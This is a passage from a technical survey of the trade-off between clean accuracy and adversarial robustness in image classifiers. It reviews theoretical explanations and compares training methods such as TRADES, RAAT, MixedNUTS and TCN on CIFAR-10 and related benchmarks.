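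The reason robust training lowers clean accuracy must depend on the perturbation budget. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. Any classifier then gives every image the same label, so its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally sized classes, can't exceed 10%. The dispute is about smaller budgets, such as 8/255, at which people can usually still recognise the image.

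### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. Each example has a label y, one fairly reliable feature and d weak ones:

y = +1 or −1, with equal probability

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

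x₂, x₃, … (d features in all) = independent draws from N(ηy, 1)

Here N(ηy, 1) is a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The reliable feature gives the right label 95% of the time. A single weak feature is right about 51% of the time, because its mean is 0.03 and its standard deviation is 1. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. A classifier that uses the sign of this average has 99.87% clean accuracy.

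An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can lower every weak feature of an example with label +1 by 0.06, so each mean goes from 0.03 to −0.03. The average then lies three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, and a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is therefore right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

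Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier for this task faces the same choice. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the two kinds of feature disagree. In about 50 of 1,000 clean examples, the reliable feature is misleading and the weak features indicate the correct class. In about 950 of 1,000 attacked examples, the reliable feature is correct and the weak features indicate the wrong class. The classifier can't distinguish the two groups, because the attacked features have exactly the distribution of the other class. If it follows the reliable feature on a fifth of such inputs, it gets 190 attacked examples right and 10 clean ones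 wrong, which are the 19% and 1% in the bound.

More data would not help, since even someone who knew the whole distribution would have to choose between clean and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that image classifiers lose clean accuracy for the same reason, because adversarial training stops them from using patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse. They found some support for this in linear classifiers for MNIST digits. Standard training gave weight even to pixels weakly related to the label, while robust training ignored them. A standard classifier trained on only the more predictive pixels was more robust, and adding weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness. But digits are far simpler than photographs, and the theorem assumes a distribution that photographs may not have.

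### Too few examples

In a second simple task, an accurate and robust classifier does exist, but the learner needs more examples to find it. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes that form round clouds of points, one centred on a vector θ and the other on −θ. The learner must estimate θ from examples.

Suppose the data have 10,000 coordinates, each entry of θ is +1 or −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and the attacker's ℓ∞ budget is 0.25. A learner with a single example can use it as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is then mostly noise, but the noise cancels over 10,000 coordinates, and clean accuracy is above 99.9%. The attacker's shift, which is ε‖w‖₁ as in any linear model, doesn't cancel. The noise makes the weights larger, so the shift is big enough to cut accuracy to roughly 50%,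 no better than guessing. Averaging ten examples removes much of the noise from the weights, and clean and adversarial accuracy are then both above 99.9%.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d in a task where one example is enough for clean accuracy. Apart from a logarithmic factor, no learning algorithm can succeed with fewer. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. Because the task is so simplified and the constants are so uncertain, this is only a weak indication of how much more data real images would need.

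Their experiments agree with the theory. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. MNIST was the exception, with only a small gap between training and test accuracy. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, and rounding each one to black or white removes most small perturbations. Rounding made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, so a defence that works on MNIST, as Wen and Itti's seemed to, may not work on photographs.

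A shortage of data in this sense explains low robust accuracy better than it explains the drop in clean accuracy, because the classifier built from ten examples is at least as accurate on clean inputs as the one built from a single example.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, supply the missing step. They show that extra training examples can make clean predictions worse even if every one of them is correct. A version of their argument with numbers starts from the true rule

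y = 4x₁ + 0x₂ + 2x₃

The learner has to find the three weights. Like a large neural network, it has more weights than examples, so many rules fit, and it picks the one with the smallest weights. From the single example (0, 0, 1), with target 2, it learns the weights (0, 0, 2). After the example (1, 1, 0) is added, with its correct target of 4, it learns (2, 2, 2). The first weight has moved towards its true value of 4, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0.

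The effect on clean error depends on how much each input varies in ordinary use. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, with average squares of 1 and 10. The extra example then raises the expected squared error from 4² × 1 = 16 to 2² × 1 + 2² × 10 = 44. The true rule fits both examples perfectly, and the learner missed it only because it is biased toward small weights. With enough further examples, (4, 0, 2) would be the only rule that fits.

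Adversarial training also adds examples that are all very close to the training images. Raghunathan and colleagues think that networks fit this local detail at the expense of the broader pattern. They reject the idea that the task itself makes lower clean accuracy unavoidable, because people can still recognise slightly perturbed images and are therefore both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had already answered this argument by pointing out that people do worse than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks also use fragile patterns that people ignore.

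The two groups also report opposite effects of adding data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the drop in clean accuracy shrank as the training set grew. Both could be right if the drop first grows and then shrinks as data is added. Min and colleagues proved in 2020 that this happens in a simple setting with small perturbations, but they checked it only on simulated data.

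### Distances between images of different classes

If two images from different classes were very close together, an attacker could turn both into the same picture, and no classifier could label both correctly. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this happens in practice in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For every image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using ℓ∞ distance.

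| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between two training images | Smallest distance from a test to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet (which contains some of the ImageNet classes), every measured distance between differently labelled images is more than twice the perturbation budget. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set differs by 54 steps out of 255 in at least one colour value, and changing each image by 8 steps would close only 16 of those steps.

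Yang and colleagues use this separation to derive a classifier that is both accurate and robust. It measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. A clean CIFAR-10 image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from every other. After a perturbation of 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from the others, so the classifier still picks the same class.

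This classifier requires access to every possible member of each class, including images that nobody has taken yet. A developer who has only the training set would have to compare a new photograph with the nearest training image pixel by pixel, which is a poor way to recognise what it shows. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only the available images, not the full distribution. They also built proof-of-concept networks that are accurate and robust on some of the datasets, but they leave open how to train such a network with existing methods.

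They argue that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply to real photographs, because it relies on overlapping classes and on a budget that is large compared with the distance between them. The measured distances are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because ℓ∞ distance counts only the largest single difference, and two photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel. No classifier for the worked task with 10,000 weak features can be both very accurate and robust, yet the classes in that task would also look well separated by this measure. Among 50,000 examples, the closest pair with different labels would be about 4 apart, more than 60 times the attacker's budget of 0.06.

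Not all datasets have separated classes, either. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports the same kind of measurement on 13 datasets, with a much lower minimum distance. Five contained nearly identical examples with different labels. In the two worst cases, separating the classes would require removing 21% and 32% of the examples.

The networks that Yang and colleagues trained are better evidence that the loss is avoidable. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. For the standard network, the figures were 100% and 93.81%. Adversarial training therefore lowered clean accuracy by only 0.16 points on the training images but by about 10 points on the test images. Under a 10-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network classified about 93%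 of training images and 43.51% of test images correctly. It was both accurate and fairly robust on the images it was trained on, but this didn't carry over to new ones.

If poor generalisation causes the loss, methods that improve generalisation should reduce it. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, they combined it with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). Clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. A standard network with dropout had 96.66% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout to plain adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and slightly lowered robust accuracy. Better generalisation therefore recovers some of the loss, but dropout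 alone recovers much less on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset.

### Attacked images that people also get wrong

All these arguments assume that the original label is still correct after the attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that attacks within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 sometimes change the image enough that the original label is no longer correct.

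They began by asking how far more computing power could raise robust accuracy. They adversarially trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted formulas to the resulting losses. For synthetic images as good as real ones, their formula is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Converted into accuracy, the remaining loss corresponds to a ceiling of about 90% on robust accuracy.

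Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting near the ceiling would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. All their experiments together used a little over 10²², so the estimate extends about eight orders of magnitude beyond anything they ran. Their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, published two years later, is less than 2 percentage points more accurate under attack and no more accurate on clean images.

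To find out what causes the ceiling, the research team had three of its members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked test images that its best network got wrong. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy, which was about 25% lower than on the clean versions of the same images. GPT-4 was right 44% of the time.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like another class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. If people would have classified all the other 7,371 test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

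The close match between 90% and 90.46% may be partly luck. Three raters from one team are a small sample, and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. The attack also targeted the network, not the raters, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them. But the study gives good reason to think no classifier should score 100% on this benchmark.

Invalid images could also explain part of the lost clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks produce them during training as well. A network trained to answer "horse" for a picture that an attack has made look like a deer will presumably make more mistakes on clean pictures of deer.

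This result also complicates the distance argument. If an attacker alters a photograph of a horse to look like a deer, the image is still much closer, pixel by pixel, to the original than to any deer in the dataset. The classifier that Yang and colleagues derived would label it "horse" and count as robust, though most people would say "deer". The idea that people are already perfect robust classifiers is also too simple at this budget.

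### Explanations from inside the network

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove that a two-layer network trained on clean inputs, each combining a few patterns from a large dictionary, has near-perfect clean accuracy but near-zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. This happens because each training step adds a small mixture of nearly all the patterns to every unit. Clean inputs barely activate this mixture because they contain only a few patterns at once, but an attacker can activate it by perturbing an input in the mixture's direction. Adversarial training removes the mixtures and gives near-perfect robust accuracy.

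In this task, then, adversarial training finds networks that are both accurate and robust, with little loss of clean accuracy. Real networks lose more. In their own experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered a ResNet-34's clean accuracy from above 80% to above 65%. Their theory may explain why standard networks are fragile, but it doesn't explain this loss of clean accuracy.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers superposition as an explanation for adversarial examples. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlaps cause little interference when only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features together. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, raising one of them by 0.1 changes the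 target by only 0.005, but raising all of them changes it by 0.5.

They tested this in toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Nobody can measure superposition directly in image networks, so they trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 models with different levels of robustness. A sparse autoencoder tries to reconstruct a network's internal activity from a small number of features. Reconstruction was better for the more robust models, which they take as a sign of less superposition. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last layer they examined from 126 to 351.

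If Gorton and Lewis are right, robust networks lose clean accuracy because they have to give up some of the features that superposition lets them store. They write that the trade-off is unavoidable if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples, but this would hold only for a network of a given size, since a larger one could store the same features with less overlap. The evidence from image networks is also indirect. A robust network might be easier to reconstruct because it discards more detail. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't change superposition in a real network to test its effect, and that it may be one cause among several.

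Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that part of the loss in clean accuracy brings no gain in robustness. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out "boundary" images, which the network classifies correctly when unperturbed but misclassifies after a perturbation of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget. They then trained again with weaker perturbations, or none, on the boundary images. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and with a suitable perturbation clean accuracy rose. Weakening the perturbations on all the other images instead seriously reduced robustness.

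Attacking the boundary images at full strength therefore seems to complicate the decision boundary without making the network more robust. Wang, Ye and colleagues attribute this to a misalignment between the input and the network's internal representation of it. In a perfectly aligned network, by their definition, halving a perturbation would halve how far it moves the internal representation. They designed a new training method around this idea of alignment. The experiment supports the claim about boundary images better than it supports misalignment as the cause, because it varied the perturbations but not the alignment.

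### Findings that would settle the question

Researchers could show that the loss of clean accuracy is a defect of current training, at least for one dataset and budget, by training a single network that matches the clean accuracy of the best standard network of the same size trained on the same data, and also keeps high robust accuracy under adaptive attacks. Repeated failures to train such a network would not prove that the loss is unavoidable, since the next method might succeed.

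To show that the loss is inherent, researchers would have to find patterns in the images that help predict the label, that an attacker can reverse within the budget, and that contain information more stable patterns lack. An indirect sign would be a gap in clean accuracy that stops shrinking as the training set grows, even for networks so large that extra size makes no difference. If the gap shrinks towards zero with more data, the shortage of data is the better explanation. If it shrinks when only the network grows, that would favour superposition, or at least some limit on capacity.

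On CIFAR-10, the evidence so far suggests that the loss of clean accuracy comes more from data and training than from an inherent trade-off. The network of Mądry and colleagues, trained on the original 50,000 images, had 87.3% clean accuracy. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, trained on 500 million mostly synthetic samples, reached 93.68% and was also far more robust. A standard network of a similar but smaller design reaches 96.0%, so a gap of at least 2 points remains, and it would probably be wider if the standard network had the same extra data. There is less evidence for larger images, and Bartoldson and colleagues leave ImageNet to future work.

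The distinction matters less to a deployer who can't get more data. A hospital with a few thousand scans of a rare disease has to accept the drop in clean accuracy either way, unless a better training method can reduce it using the same scans.

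## Methods that keep more of the clean accuracy

Developers have tried to recover the lost clean accuracy by changing the training loss, the training data, the way a deployed system combines predictions, and the rule for choosing among trained models. Their results are easy to misread, because any defence can gain clean accuracy by becoming less robust. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, a ResNet-18 given plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 has 84.07% clean accuracy and 43.10% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at the same budget. When trained at 4/255 instead, it has 88.51% clean accuracy and 36.57% accuracy under the same 8/255 attack. Halving the training budget raises clean accuracy by 4.4 points and lowers robust accuracy by 6.5 points. A new method is worth having only if it improves on that trade-off or raises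 one accuracy without lowering the other.

### TRADES: separating two kinds of error

TRADES, the variant of adversarial training from Zhang and colleagues, starts by splitting the errors a model makes under attack. Some of them are on images that the model misclassifies even when nobody has altered them. The share of these images is the natural error. The others are on images that the model classifies correctly when clean, but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to push them across it. Their share is the boundary error, so

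robust error = natural error + boundary error

The training loss has one term for each:

min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The left-hand term compares the network's output for the clean image with the correct label. The right-hand term compares its output for the attacked copy x′ with its output for the clean image, and β (which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ) sets the weight of this term. Plain adversarial training compares only the attacked output with the label, so a developer can't control clean accuracy separately.

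The attack inside TRADES searches for the perturbation that changes the model's output most. It starts from a tiny random shift of the clean image, because with no shift the clean and perturbed outputs are identical and the gradient is zero. Adversarial logit pairing also penalises the difference between these two outputs, but its attack is designed to cause a wrong label, so it may miss the perturbation that would make the penalty largest.

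Zhang and colleagues tested two weights on CIFAR-10 with a large network, WideResNet-34-10, and a perturbation limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. They used 20-step PGD as the attack. The two error columns are calculated from the accuracies.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% | 12.70% | 40.26% |
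| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 11.36% | 39.50% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 15.08% | 28.31% |

Standard training gave the same design 95.29% clean accuracy. TRADES with β = 1 has higher clean and robust accuracy than plain adversarial training. Raising β from 1 to 6 lowers clean accuracy by 3.7 points and raises robust accuracy by 7.5 points, which is worthwhile once a third of inputs are attacks. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, that threshold falls to 0.5%. Running the PGD attack for 1,000 steps lowered robust accuracy by only about 0.2 points, so the gain doesn't depend on the attack being short.

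If β is too large, the model may give the same answer to every input, because that is the easiest way to make all its outputs agree. Zhang and colleagues show that in a simple two-class task, their objective approaches this constant classifier as β grows.

Other groups have had less success with TRADES. Wang, Ye and colleagues found that, compared with plain adversarial training, TRADES lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy by more than 3 points (from 82.92% to 79.67%) and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by less than 1 point (from 46.74% to 47.62%). On a pretrained vision transformer, Wang, Ding and Wang found that TRADES improved both slightly, from 85.04% to 86.24% on clean images and from 41.16% to 41.38% under AutoAttack.

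Gowal and others reported in 2020 that plain adversarial training reaches similar trade-offs if the developer adjusts the training budget. The figures for ResNet-18 are consistent with this. When Zhang and colleagues lowered β from 5 to 1, the network gained 5.3 points of clean accuracy and lost 6.0 points of robust accuracy, which is close to the effect of halving the budget. TRADES needs little more computation than plain adversarial training, about one extra pass per update for the clean images, and its main practical benefit is probably that β is a convenient way to control the trade-off.

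### Robust Alignment: weaker attacks near the boundary

Wang, Ye and colleagues found that training with full-strength attacks on images near the decision boundary lowers clean accuracy without making the network more robust. Their training method, RAAT, therefore perturbs those images by a smaller, fixed amount and attacks the others at full strength.

It also adds a term to the loss. For each training image, the procedure makes two randomly altered copies (different crops, for example), attacks both, and blends the attacked copies pixel by pixel. The network's output for the blend should match the same blend of its outputs for the two copies before the attack. If the blend is 30% of one copy and 70% of the other, and the network gives the unattacked copies probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for "horse", the target for the blend is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69. For small perturbations, this term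 penalises curvature in the network's output, which encourages the output to change steadily as the input changes.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with RAAT reached 83.69% accuracy on clean images and 47.94% under AutoAttack, which are 0.8 and 1.2 points higher than with plain adversarial training. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, RAAT raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points but left clean accuracy practically unchanged, at 87.54% compared with 87.49%.

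These improvements are real but small. A standard ResNet-18 has about 95% clean accuracy, and RAAT recovers less than one of the 12 points lost to adversarial training. An earlier method, Cons-AT, which trains the network to give similar outputs for two attacked copies of an image, had already reached 83.42% and 47.72%. RAAT's lead over it is about the size of the variation between training runs. Attacking two copies of every image should also roughly double the computation needed to generate attacks, and Wang, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that computation remains a concern.

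One ranking of methods on CIFAR-100 uses the plain mean of clean and robust accuracy, which is the accuracy expected when half of all inputs are adversarial. RAAT ranks first, with 58.53% clean and 25.65% robust accuracy. MMA, a method from 2020, ranks near the bottom with 60.60% and 18.40%, but it would classify more inputs correctly than RAAT in any deployment where less than about 22% of inputs are adversarial.

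### Unlabelled and generated images

The robustness term in TRADES doesn't use the correct label, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so developers can compute it on images that nobody has labelled. Carmon and others (2019) built robust self-training on this idea:

1. Train a standard classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets.

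The classifier in step 1 doesn't have to be robust, because it only labels clean images. In the two-cloud example based on the work of Schmidt and colleagues, the fragile classifier built from one labelled point could label ten new points with hardly any mistakes. Averaging those ten points would give a robust classifier, so ten unlabelled examples can replace ten labelled ones.

Wang, Ye and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, in which the number of unlabelled examples needed grows roughly as √d. Their experiments don't quite match the theorem, because they use altered copies of the training images instead of additional unlabelled examples. They do this because comparisons of adversarial training conventionally exclude extra data, but the copies contain much less new information than new photographs would.

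Carmon and others used a first classifier to label 500,000 extra images, then added them to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. On RobustBench, their WideResNet-28-10 has 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% under AutoAttack. In experiments by Wang, Ye and colleagues, the same design had 87.49% and 50.96% after plain adversarial training. Both accuracies are higher with the extra images, so the added robustness did not come from giving up clean accuracy. But conditions were unusually good, because the extra images came from the same collection as CIFAR-10. Images that look different from the real inputs would help less, and any mistakes the first classifier makes end up in the new training set.

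A developer without extra photographs can generate training images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images step by step and can be trained on the original training set alone. Wang, Pang and others (2023) adversarially trained a WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million generated images, and RobustBench lists it at 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% under AutoAttack. With standard training, the same design reaches 96.0% clean accuracy, so the drop is about 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 after plain adversarial training. None of the changes to the loss function described above comes close to keeping as much clean accuracy.

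Training on generated images takes more computation, because the developer has to train the generator, produce millions of images, and then train the network for much longer on the larger dataset. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, needed about 500 million samples. The generated images also have to be good enough for the network to learn from, and a developer with only a few thousand real images may not have enough to train a useful generator.

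### AdvProp: adversarial examples for clean accuracy

AdvProp, from Xie and others (2019), uses adversarial examples to raise clean accuracy above that of standard training. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature using its average and spread over the current batch. These statistics differ between attacked and clean images, so statistics computed on a mixture suit neither. AdvProp keeps separate statistics for each kind of image but shares nearly all the other parameters. After training, the developer discards the adversarial statistics and runs the network with the clean ones.

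AdvProp trains a network on both clean and adversarial images, with separate batch normalization layers for each. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large network, by 0.7 points and improved accuracy on images with distortions such as noise and blur. Training takes more compute because adversarial images must be generated for every batch, but prediction takes no extra compute.

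AdvProp isn't a defence against the attacks in this comparison. The deployed network uses only the statistics for clean images, and training never requires it to resist an attack while using them. AdvProp may be useful to a deployer who wants higher clean accuracy, but they should not count on any robust accuracy without testing for it. The result mainly shows that training on adversarial examples doesn't have to lower clean accuracy, at least if the network can treat them differently from clean ones.

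### Combining a standard and a robust model

A deployer can also leave both models as they are and combine their answers. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, take a weighted average of the probabilities that a standard and a robust model give to each class i:

mixed probability of i = (1 − α) · standard probability of i + α · robust probability of i

Combining the standard and robust models works, even though an attack can make the standard model completely confident in a wrong answer, because the robust model tends to be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Bai and colleagues measure this confidence by the robust model's confidence margin, the gap between the probabilities of its two highest-ranked classes.

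Suppose that α = 0.8 and an attacker has altered a picture of a horse so that the standard model gives "deer" a probability of 1. The robust model gives "horse" 0.70 and "deer" 0.10. The mixture then gives "horse" 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56 and "deer" 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.28, so it classifies the picture correctly. On a clean picture of another horse, the robust model wrongly favors "deer", with 0.40 against 0.30 for "horse", while the standard model gives "horse" a probability of 1. The mixture gives "horse" 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.44 and "deer" 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32, so the standard model's output corrects the robust model's mistake.

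When the standard model is certain, the robust model can overrule it only if it prefers its own answer by more than

(1 − α) / α

which is 0.25 for α = 0.8. If α is below one half, this threshold is greater than 1. No difference between two probabilities can be that large, so the standard model always decides and the mixture has no robustness. This is why Bai and colleagues keep α at one half or higher.

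The threshold also explains how the mixture fails. An attacker can succeed by lowering the robust model's confidence until the standard model's wrong answer wins, even if the robust model is still right. On clean images, the standard model can't correct a mistake that the robust model makes with high confidence. MixedNUTS reduces both problems by transforming the robust model's outputs so that large margins grow relative to small ones. The transformation has only three parameters, which an algorithm chooses without retraining either network.

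MixedNUTS also sets the standard model's probability to 1 for its top class and 0 for all others. This gives the model's correct answers more weight on clean images. It adds little to the model's influence under attack, when the model usually already gives its top class a probability near 1.

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS had 7.86 points more clean accuracy than the best robust model that did not use mixing, and 0.87 points less robust accuracy. By the break-even formula, the single robust model would be better only if more than 90% of inputs were attacks. If errors on attacked inputs were 100 times as harmful as errors on clean inputs, that threshold would fall to 8%. MixedNUTS loses far less robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained than lowering the training budget does.

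Adaptive smoothing, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, varies α with the input. It trains an additional network to estimate how likely each input is to be an attack, and raises α accordingly. On CIFAR-10 it has 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy, compared with 95.19% and 69.71% for MixedNUTS. MixedNUTS needs no extra training, which makes it easier to use on large datasets such as ImageNet.

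Bunzel reports a gap of −4.27 points for MixedNUTS, the smallest on VanillaBench's main CIFAR-10 track. That figure matches the gap calculated from adaptive smoothing's clean accuracy. Using MixedNUTS's own clean accuracy gives −4.31, a difference too small to matter to a deployer.

Both methods have to run two networks for every prediction, which may be too slow for a phone or a robot. They also need careful testing because an all-or-nothing output masks the gradient, so Bai and colleagues used strengthened attacks designed for the mixture as well as AutoAttack. Part of the gain in clean accuracy comes from the standard model's larger training data, which in the ImageNet experiments included ImageNet-21k. Deployers can fairly count this part of the gain because they can choose any standard model, but it is little evidence that robust training itself has improved.

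### Models with an adjustable setting

Bai and colleagues point out that a deployer can change the balance of a mixture after training. Other methods build a similar control into a single network. Once-for-all adversarial training (Wang, Chen and others, 2020) draws a random weight for the adversarial loss during training and gives that weight to the network as an extra input. Small added layers convert the weight into a scale and a shift for each group of features, and the network keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images, much as AdvProp does. The developer can then choose any weight at prediction time. Wang, Chen and others reported accuracies similar to or better than those of networks trained separately for each weight.

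*Towards One-for-All Robustness* uses the perturbation budget as the additional input. Its network, TCN, changes an internal feature h to

(1 + Γ(ε)) · h + B(ε)

where a small network computes the scale Γ and the shift B from ε. During training, each attack uses a budget drawn from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The extra layers add 4.6% to the parameters of a ResNet-18 and less than 0.1% to the computation for a prediction. Keeping five separate networks would take about five times as many parameters.

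One experiment varied how often training sampled a budget of zero, meaning an unaltered image. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies under PGD, with the network set to the budget the attacker used.

| Share of draws that are clean | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.08% | 43.45% | 94.19% | 48.27% |
| 33% | 92.77% | 44.85% | 94.56% | 46.63% |
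| 43% | 93.85% | 45.16% | 94.35% | 45.36% |
| 50% | 93.62% | 44.23% | 94.91% | 43.71% |

Raising the share of clean examples from 20% to 33% increased the ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 92.08% to 92.77%, and robust accuracy also rose. In the larger network, going from 20% to 50% gained 0.7 points of clean accuracy but lost 4.6 points of robust accuracy at 8/255, a worse trade-off than halving the training budget. Using more clean examples is easy to try, but one network's result doesn't carry over to another.

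No single setting of the network gives both accuracies in a table row. The ResNet-18 in the 43% row has 93.85% clean accuracy when set to zero, but only 11.68% accuracy under attack at 8/255. When it is set to 8/255, its accuracy is 45.16% under attack and 87.44% on clean images. Whoever deploys the network has to choose the setting before knowing whether an input is an attack.

If the deployer uses one setting for all inputs, the break-even formula applies as it would to two separate models. Compared with the zero setting, the strongest setting loses 6.4 points of clean accuracy and gains 33.5 points of robust accuracy, so it is better when more than 16% of inputs are attacks, or more than 0.19% at a cost ratio of 100. Unlike with two separate models, the deployer can change the setting during a wave of attacks without retraining or replacing anything.

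A detector could instead choose the setting for each input, which *Towards One-for-All Robustness* leaves to future work. Attackers could then target the detector, since the network would use its weak setting for any attacked image the detector classified as clean. Designers would therefore have to test the detector and the network together against an adaptive attack.

TCN also compares less well with plain training under AutoAttack, a stronger test than PGD. At TCN's strongest setting, its ResNet-18 reaches 45.16% under PGD, compared with 43.10% for a plainly trained counterpart. Under AutoAttack, it reaches 25.28%, compared with 31.29%. The WideResNet-28-10 reaches 24.47% under AutoAttack, compared with 37.51% for its plainly trained counterpart. These results contradict the paper's claim that TCN matches or exceeds the best separately trained model at every budget and under every attack.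 The ResNet-18 baseline is also weak, since Wang, Ye and colleagues measured 46.74% under AutoAttack for a plainly trained ResNet-18.

### A fixed allowance for lost clean accuracy

With most of these methods, the developer has to accept whatever clean accuracy training produces. Kira and colleagues instead looked for the most robust place-recognition model within their 5-point limit on lost clean accuracy. Every three passes of training, they measured accuracy on clean validation images and under attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. They kept the saved version that had the highest average accuracy under the two attacks while staying within the limit.

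Plain adversarial training never met the limit, so they developed a gentler method, ARAFT, which fine-tunes the pretrained model on a loss with three parts:

- the model's original loss on clean images;
- a ranking loss, which requires an attacked photograph to match its place better than it matches similar-looking other places;
- an anchor, which penalises the distance between the new model's description of the attacked photograph and the original model's description of the clean one.

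Training also begins with one pass without attacks, then raises the attack budget gradually over the next five.

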